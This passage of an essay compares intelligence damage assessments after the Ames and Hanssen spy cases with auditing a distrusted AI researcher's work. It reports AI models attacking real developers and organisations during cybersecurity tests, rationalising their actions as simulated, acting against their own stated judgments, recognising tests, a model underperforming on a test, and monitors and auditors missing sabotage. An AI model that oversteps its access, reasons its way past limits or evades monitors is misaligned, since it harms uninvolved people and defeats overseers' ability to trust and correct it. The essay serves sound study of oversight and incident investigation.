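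*KGB_laf*, a mailing-list post (Young, 1995), summarised an August 1995 New York Times article reporting that the CIA still had not established the full damage. Ames also slowed the work because he often had not known the real names or roles of the people he betrayed. If he remembered giving away "an engineer who worked on submarines", someone had to search the files for every source who fitted the description and find out what had happened to each.

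Hanssen knew more names, but his questioners trusted him less. He met them almost weekly after his plea. In May 2002 an American official told the Los Angeles Times that doubts about his truthfulness would "require more time to resolve". Assessors who have to check a confession line by line may save little time, though they can use it to decide where to look.

A finished assessment can also become out of date when another spy is discovered, as the Ames assessment did after Hanssen's arrest. The DOJ inspector general's 2003 report recommended a permanent FBI unit to look for moles and determine how lost sources and operations had been betrayed. This was a good idea because a temporary team has usually dispersed by the time new evidence arrives. The inspector general's later *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* covered the FBI's reforms but did not reassess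 the damage.

### Who caused the losses of 1985

Howard, Ames and Hanssen all gave Moscow the names of American sources, some of them the same. The Cipher Brief's *Remembering Aldrich Ames and the Lives He Destroyed*, an article by a former CIA officer, lists ten dead sources when discussing Ames's betrayals. At least four of the ten were betrayed by more than one person.

Adolf Tolkachev was an engineer who had given the CIA designs for Soviet military radars. The KGB arrested him four days before Aldrich Ames handed over his main list of agents on 13 June 1985. Edward Lee Howard, whom the CIA had been preparing for a post in Moscow before it dismissed him, very probably betrayed Tolkachev first. Ames also betrayed Tolkachev by naming him, but did not cause the arrest.

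Hanssen had identified Polyakov to the GRU several years before Ames named him. Ames was first to name Motorin and Martynov, in June 1985, and Hanssen named them that October. Martynov flew home to Moscow in November. Hanssen's information may have reassured the KGB that Ames was telling the truth, but the KGB would probably have arrested Motorin and Martynov anyway, as it did other sources on Ames's list. The inspector general's finding that Hanssen "contributed to" at least three executions is about as precise as the evidence allows.

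Because of this overlap, adding up the victims attributed to each spy would count some people twice. Judging a source's reports depends on knowing which spy named him first, Ames in Martynov's case and Hanssen in Polyakov's.

The division of blame mattered a great deal to the CIA officers who had handled these sources. According to the Cipher Brief article, many of them wondered for years whether their own mistakes had led to the arrests, until they learned that a colleague was a spy.

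### The claim that one mole was never found

Several losses in 1985 do not fit the known dates. The strangest is the loss of Gordievsky, the KGB officer who spied for Britain. The KGB ordered him back to Moscow from London in mid-May, but Ames said he did not name Gordievsky until 13 June. Sergei Bokhan, a GRU officer in Athens who was spying for the CIA, also received a suspicious order to return home in May, and fled to the United States instead.

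A 2015 Smithsonian Magazine article on the losses raised the possibility of a fourth mole besides Howard, Ames and Hanssen. Bearden, the former head of the CIA's Soviet division, thought there had been one. In his book on the CIA's secret search after Ames's arrest, Baer argues that a Soviet spy may have reached a senior position in the agency. Prosecutors have never charged anyone as the fourth mole, and the public evidence is circumstantial.

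A simpler explanation for Gordievsky's recall to Moscow is that Ames gave the wrong date for betraying him. Ames had been in touch with the KGB since 16 April and had offered information on three supposed agents in his first note. He had little to gain by lying about whether it was May or June, but he was a heavy drinker recalling events from nine years earlier. The KGB might also have come to suspect Gordievsky without a mole's help. It questioned him in Moscow but left him free long enough to escape in July, so it may have had only a vague lead in May.

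Other evidence for an unknown mole is weaker still. Soon after Ames's arrest, the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Chief Sees Risk of Wider Spy Problem* quoted a source who thought it unlikely that he could have got the later documents by himself. Another source replied that an officer with 31 years' service could have done so without much difficulty. The Moscow Times' *Ames* reported that when an interviewer asked Ames whether there were other moles in the CIA, he answered "Probably". He was poorly placed to know, because the KGB had good reason to keep its spies from knowing about each other.

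A few unexplained losses would be likely even if the CIA had found every mole. Sources make mistakes, neighbours report them, and surveillance teams sometimes find them by chance. But a service can't dismiss such losses, as Hanssen's case showed. The claim about a fourth mole is unproved, and proving it would take an enemy file or a defector.

### What the senators said the Ames team had missed

Specter and Kerrey said in December 1995 that the full damage was still unknown. They noted that Haver's team had not read all the suspect reports and had left the State Department out of its assessment.

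Because the team had concentrated on the reports that readers considered important, it could not say how many of the others lacked a necessary warning. If it had read 300 of those others, chosen at random, and found none that lacked a necessary warning, it could have been about 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 100 of the rest lacked one. That would have been much less work than reading every report, and it would have given the senators an estimate to discuss.

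The omission of the State Department is more puzzling. Woolsey had sent its intelligence bureau a copy of his original order, which warned that Haver might need help from other departments. The Pentagon could judge whether a report on a missile had changed a purchase, but State Department officials helped negotiate arms treaties and followed Soviet politics closely, so they were better placed to judge whether a report on Gorbachev had changed a negotiating position. Their evidence would have made Deutch's findings on treaties and Soviet politics more convincing.

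The State Department's later preliminary study partly met the senators' objection, although the department was judging its own decisions. The Senate Intelligence Committee held five hearings on the Ames case in 1995 and 1996, and in January 1997 it still thought the true damage might "never be known".

### What the spies' deaths close off

Philby died in Russia in 1988, and Howard died there in 2002. Hanssen died in prison in June 2023, and Ames died in January 2026 after almost 32 years in prison. Montes, who left prison in January 2023, is the only one of these five spies investigators could still question.

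Prosecutors said the Russians had paid Hanssen $1.4 million in cash and diamonds, though part of it was in a foreign account that he may never have been able to use. He died without accounting for much of what he did receive, and the inspector general found his answers about his finances "particularly problematic". If one of those payments was for a delivery that nobody has identified, the FBI can no longer ask him what was in it.

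The most useful question left for Ames was probably when he first mentioned Gordievsky. Investigators can still compare new evidence with the transcripts of his debriefings, but they can't ask him about a newly discovered KGB cable. How much this matters depends on what he would have remembered at 84 about a few weeks in the spring of 1985. A dated KGB record of the first suspicion against Gordievsky would be more useful than another interview, but any such record is in Moscow.

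## Re-examining the work of an AI researcher that is no longer trusted

A company that has kept an old AI model can start a new copy at any time and ask it about its work, whereas nobody can question Ames or Hanssen again. Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, thinks agencies will need to be able to question AI systems this way because they are beginning to give them the kind of trust that Hanssen, Ames and Philby had. In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that within a couple of years AI tools on the agency's analytic platforms would "help draft key judgments".

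Graves treats Hanssen and Ames as insiders who understood the checks on them well enough to get round them. Philby is closer to her main concern, which is that an AI system that chooses, ranks and summarises reports narrows the evidence before an analyst considers it. If officials later find that the system was distorting its summaries, its maker can correct the model but can't recall an intelligence estimate. Graves therefore argues that a damage assessment must also cover "AI-shaped analysis". She wants agencies to record which papers each system influenced, because officials who discover a fault six months later "would need to know which judgments to reopen".

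She doesn't say how they would reopen them. Neither do Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum from the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI. They cite Hanssen and Montes as examples of insiders and want the American government to treat AI models in sensitive posts as insiders too. They ask for hostile testing before a model starts work, continuous monitoring, and controls that limit the harm it could do. If a model shows disqualifying behaviour, they want officials to cut off its access promptly and hold a formal review. They set out no method for reassessing what the model had already produced, so an agency could follow all of their advice, remove a faulty model within an hour, and still have a year of its conclusions in the files.

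The same problem arises in research. An AI researcher is an AI system that plans, runs or writes up studies, and some of those studies concern the safety of later AI systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has warned that misbehaviour by models doing such work could make future models less safe in ways that are hard to detect. The Decoder reported that in May 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, described 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some that involved fabricated results.

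### The evidence an AI system leaves

Someone re-examining an AI researcher's work would start with much better records than Haver had. An AI system's transcript can contain far more than an access log like Hanssen's, including every document the system received, every command it issued, and its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do next. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that companies keep these activity logs for investigators, along with documentation of the system and information about the tools it used.

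Such a transcript would show which results the AI researcher had seen but not reported, so omissions would be much easier to find than they were in Montes's papers. But in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) warns investigators to treat transcripts from a possibly hostile system as untrusted.

An assessor can also rerun the work, if the company has kept enough records of it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an article on how to investigate alarming behaviour by AI models, lists the full transcript and snapshots of the files the model was working on as the minimum. These may not be enough if the model used outside services, since a website it consulted in March may have changed by November. Investigators can use another model to imitate the missing services, but the rerun will then differ somewhat from the original work.

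A rerun needs a comparison, because a model's choices vary from one run to the next. Suppose an AI researcher reached a wrong result and the assessor blames its twelfth step. He restores the files to their earlier state, substitutes a better twelfth step and lets the system continue from there ten times. Eight runs reach the right result. He then does the same with the original twelfth step, and six of ten runs reach the right result. The better step therefore accounts for only two of the eight successes, and the system would probably have achieved the other six by trying again.

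*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used this comparison to test how well AI models diagnose other models' failures. The test covered 62 failed tasks from the simulated back office of an online shop. Each diagnosing model could replace one action, and its score was the improvement over rerunning the original action. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points, but there were five failures that no model could repair. The results are encouraging, but they come from a simulation that the experimenters could restore exactly, and the failures were honest mistakes. A research project that ran for weeks on shared computers would be much harder to restore. An AI researcher that wanted to mislead might also spread a flaw over several steps, so that replacing any one of them would make little difference.

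Investigators can also partly examine a model's internal activity, while Hanssen's debriefers had no comparable way to examine his thoughts. A model represents information internally as long lists of numbers, and the AI company Anthropic has developed a tool that turns some of them into readable text. Graves describes a case in which an Anthropic model cheated on a training task, and the tool produced text about how to avoid detection.

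In other ways, assessing a spy's damage was easier than re-examining an AI researcher's work. The KGB had paid Ames and Hanssen, corresponded with them and kept files, so evidence existed that neither man controlled. Assessors also knew the spies had worked for Moscow, so they could start with subjects that mattered there, such as weapons technology and arms control. An AI researcher that has simply gone wrong has no handler whose interests might suggest where to look for bad results.

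The lack of a human motive also makes a model's own words easy to misread. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) separates the evidence that an AI system did something from the evidence about why. In the paper, saying that a system "believed" something means only that its written reasoning contained the statement. Two investigations in the autumn of 2026 showed why this precaution is sensible. Both concerned Anthropic models that had attacked real people or organisations during cybersecurity tests. Neither case involved research findings, but the investigators had to work out from the records how far to trust a system's account of itself.

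### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

In July 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute test with internet access, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software developer who had nothing to do with the test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the institute had found no resulting harm and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour it might have missed.

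Mythos 5 had written during the test that the people it was attacking were "personas", meaning simulated characters. If it had good grounds for writing that, most of the fault lay with the test. In its first statement, in August, UK AISI said that its analysis of what the model had understood gave "a mixed picture".

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the question for the institute by altering the model's record of its own work. A model can take in only so much text at once, so during a long task it periodically replaces this record with a summary. The investigators took the summary from just before a harmful step and added facts to it, for example that the developer was a real person unconnected with the test. Copies of the model then resumed the task from the altered summary, while a simulator with no internet access supplied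 the result of each action. Separately, the investigators asked copies with the same summary whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

Mythos 5's answers did not match its behaviour. After about four added facts, on average, it answered more often than not that an attack would break the rules and harm a real person. But with 16 added facts, it still attacked in every run the investigators observed. When they also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

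People also show this gap between words and deeds. Hanssen told a priest that he had spied and later spied again, and if a debriefer had asked him whether betraying sources was wrong, he might well have said yes. The experiment shows that an assessor would learn little by asking an AI researcher whether it would ever leave out an inconvenient result, because it could answer "no" every time and still leave one out in the middle of a long project.

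The investigators found the same gap in six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, but the finding depended partly on how they worded the question. When they asked only whether the developer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

The investigators also examined the arguments Mythos 5 gave for calling the developer simulated. The model often concluded that he was an AI because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The investigators listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable for the model to carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect it arose because training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks, but they say their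 evidence for that cause is indirect.

If an AI researcher reasoned in this way, its errors would be worse than random ones, which partly cancel out over a hundred studies. Errors that always favour finishing the task would make each study look more successful than it was, and a reader who compared them would find that they agreed.

A serious weakness of the rerun method is that the model may notice it. The investigators left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of this experiment because it so often reasoned that its surroundings were simulated. They also ran a broader test with 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 carried an attack through to its last stage in 60 percent of runs, while Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 percent and its Opus 5.5 never did. The later models were also much better at recognising that someone was testing their conduct, and the investigators could not tell how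 much of the drop came from that. An AI researcher that behaves well in a rerun may therefore have behaved differently in the original work.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic at first accepted its models' account of some incidents in its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described three cases, found by reviewing 141,006 test runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Each model had been told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test arrangements were more to blame than the model. The models had often written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic thought this belief was arguably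 reasonable.

A month later, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was analysing the incidents in depth. In September it withdrew the July explanation and said it should have avoided such strong claims about its Claude models "based solely on what Claude said it believed". An intelligence assessor makes the same mistake by accepting a confession before checking it.

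One of the new experiments used fresh copies of Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. Anthropic showed them the evidence that the original had received, one piece at a time and without the history of the task. The copies judged that 79 percent of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the original had clearly treated the evidence as real in its written reasoning in only three cases, or about 1 percent. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the copies had to answer a direct question and the original did not. But the original had described 72 percent of the evidence as part of the simulation.

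An assessor can give an AI researcher's evidence to fresh copies of it that took no part in the work. The DIA could have given Montes's evidence to other analysts, but not to a second Montes who had never worked on Cuba. If the copies interpret a set of measurements differently from the original, something in the course of the work probably influenced the original. If they agree, the assessor learns less, because the copies may share the original's fault.

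Reruns also cast doubt on a reassuring result. In July Anthropic had pointed out that the newest of the three models stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real. When the company reran the model from points in the same transcript, the model kept attacking in most of the runs, so the original result may have been luck. An assessor would need to be just as cautious about a single honest correction in an AI researcher's records.

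Anthropic could pause the record at any point and ask a copy of Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The answers varied with when and how the investigators asked. Soon after the model settled on its plan, up to about 88 percent of answers admitted that its actions might. Almost none did later in the task, but the share jumped again after the model replaced its record with a summary. The copies admitted possible harm in 27 percent of answers when the investigators described the question as a private note, and in 13 percent otherwise. When the investigators pressed copies that had admitted some risk, 56 percent withdrew the admission and only 7 percent stopped or cut back what they were doing.

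Anthropic used two tools to read the model's internal activity, and the results "weakly suggested" that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state. This evidence is limited because one tool can produce false explanations and the other only scores single words. Anthropic says it still trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them, but unlike the tools' results, both depend on the model's honesty.

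Small details can also change the result of a rerun. Anthropic found that one unambiguous line saying that a system was real stopped Mythos 5 from continuing on its original course every time. The British investigators had added 16 facts to a summary without stopping it once. The incidents differed, but the position of the new information may explain some of the contrast. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90 percent of the time when it was the last thing the model read, and 40 percent of the time when it came three steps earlier. An assessor who tried only one version of a rerun could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

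The July search had also missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed more closely. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

No human staff could have read 9.2 million transcripts, so Anthropic had little choice but to use an AI model. However, it used Claude to look for misconduct by Claude. Anthropic's own tests show the risk: new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

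Anthropic was also investigating its own product, much as the DIA had judged the effect of reports it had passed on itself. The company's willingness to publish a less flattering explanation makes its findings more believable. It has also agreed to let METR investigate independently for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. In July, METR had published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents, including the questions to answer and the access they might need.

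### Sorting 600 results

To see how an assessor might divide up the work, suppose a company has used an AI researcher for a year to study the safety of its next model. The AI researcher has produced 600 results when the company finds good reason to distrust it.

The assessor first identifies the results that someone can check without trusting their author. There are 450 of these. Some are mathematical proofs that a separate program can verify, and others are measurements that staff can recalculate from the original data, using software the AI researcher did not write. The other 150 results depend on the AI researcher's judgement. It may have dismissed an odd reading as an equipment fault, or chosen one of several possible experiments and reported that the danger was small.

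The assessor should do this sorting without the AI researcher's help, and he should read the results as well as rerun the measurements. A repeatable measurement can still address the wrong question, in which case it belongs with the 150. He also can't treat the 450 as evidence that the rest are sound, just as the CIA couldn't clear a source by checking the source's reports.

Thirty of the 150 results that rest on judgement contributed to the company's decision to release the new model. The assessor has three people review each of the 30, and each person spends ten hours per result. The other 120 stay available with a warning attached to each. The reviews take 900 hours, a little under half a year's work for one person. Reviewing all 600 results this way would take 18,000 hours, or about nine years.

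Suppose each of the three reviewers has an independent 30 percent chance of catching a planted flaw. A flaw then has a 34 percent chance of getting past all three reviewers (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If three of the 30 results contained planted flaws, the reviewers would find about two of them on average, and they would find all three flaws only 28 percent of the time.

A catch rate of 30 percent is not too pessimistic. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that human auditors with full research records did not tell trustworthy projects from untrustworthy ones significantly better than chance.

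More reviewers would help if they were independent. Nine reviews of each result would take 2,700 hours and let only about 4 percent of flaws through. But suppose half of the flaws are of a kind that no reviewer would notice, and each reviewer catches the other half 60 percent of the time. The average catch rate is still 30 percent, but 53 percent of flaws would survive three reviews, and at least half would survive however many reviewers the company added. The company could not discover this from the reviewers' average scores, which are the same in both cases. The best protection is to choose reviewers who differ in training and methods, including people as well as models from other companies.

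Reviewers also object to sound results. If each reviewer objects to one in five, about 13 of the 27 sound results will receive at least one objection. A company that threw out every result with an objection would lose far more good work than bad, as the CIA did when it followed Angleton's suspicions. An objection is a reason to look again, preferably by giving the original question and data to a team that has not seen the AI researcher's answer.

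Before paying for any of this, the assessor should set aside all 30 results together and ask whether the remaining evidence would have justified the release. If so, the reviews are less urgent. If not, the company has to reconsider the release, because three reviews that miss a third of planted flaws are not enough to restore confidence in it.

### Where the comparison with a spy fails

Haver's team could divide the CIA's sources into betrayed, doubtful and apparently untouched because the KGB had to find and deal with each person separately. A fault in an AI model is in every copy of it. If a company ran 500 copies of one AI researcher, it could not clear the work of 499 by showing that only one had misbehaved. Assessors had to find out when Hanssen started spying, but a fault from a model's training is there from its first day of work. It is more useful to find out which other versions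 have the same fault, and the British investigation suggests that these may include models from other companies.

There is also far more material to review. Haver's team identified about 900 reports over nine years, while Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts within weeks. An assessor can reduce the reading by concentrating on results that informed important decisions, but he will probably still need AI models to do most of it. He could plant known errors in some of the records to measure how many the models catch, but this would only tell him about the kinds of error he thought to plant.

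The largest difference from a double agent case is that the AI researcher's errors may have been unintentional. When a controlled source sent the CIA a false report, someone in Moscow had usually chosen it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases in which a model did something alarming and a closer look suggested an innocent explanation. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, deliberately did badly on a mathematics test, apparently because it often mistook a document about the consequences of a high score for an instruction to score low. Someone who saw only the scores might have suspected a plot. The article counts a bad action as a mistake if the system did harm without realising it, and as misalignment if it knew it was going against the user's wishes. It also warns that several motives could usually explain the same behaviour.

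Graves would leave plain errors out of counterintelligence and treat a model's invented answer as an accuracy problem. Pistillo and colleagues count carelessness and mistakes as insider risks. Their wider definition suits a damage assessment better, because a false result misleads readers just as badly whether or not anyone planted it.

Intent still matters when the assessor decides where to look next. An AI researcher that planted errors would probably put them where they affected decisions, while honest mistakes should be about as common in work that nobody used. In the invented case, reviewers could compare the 30 results behind the release with 30 drawn at random from the other 120. Serious errors in six of the first group and one of the second would be weak evidence of intent, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 20, and questions about a release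 may be harder to answer.

The errors could also come from a habit acquired in training, like the one the British investigators suspected in Mythos 5. They would then be most common where the AI researcher could report that it had finished its task by reading the evidence generously. An assessor could start with results for which it explained away a failed test, dropped an awkward measurement or declared success after many attempts. The assessor would look for what training had rewarded, much as Haver's team could look for what Moscow wanted Washington to believe.
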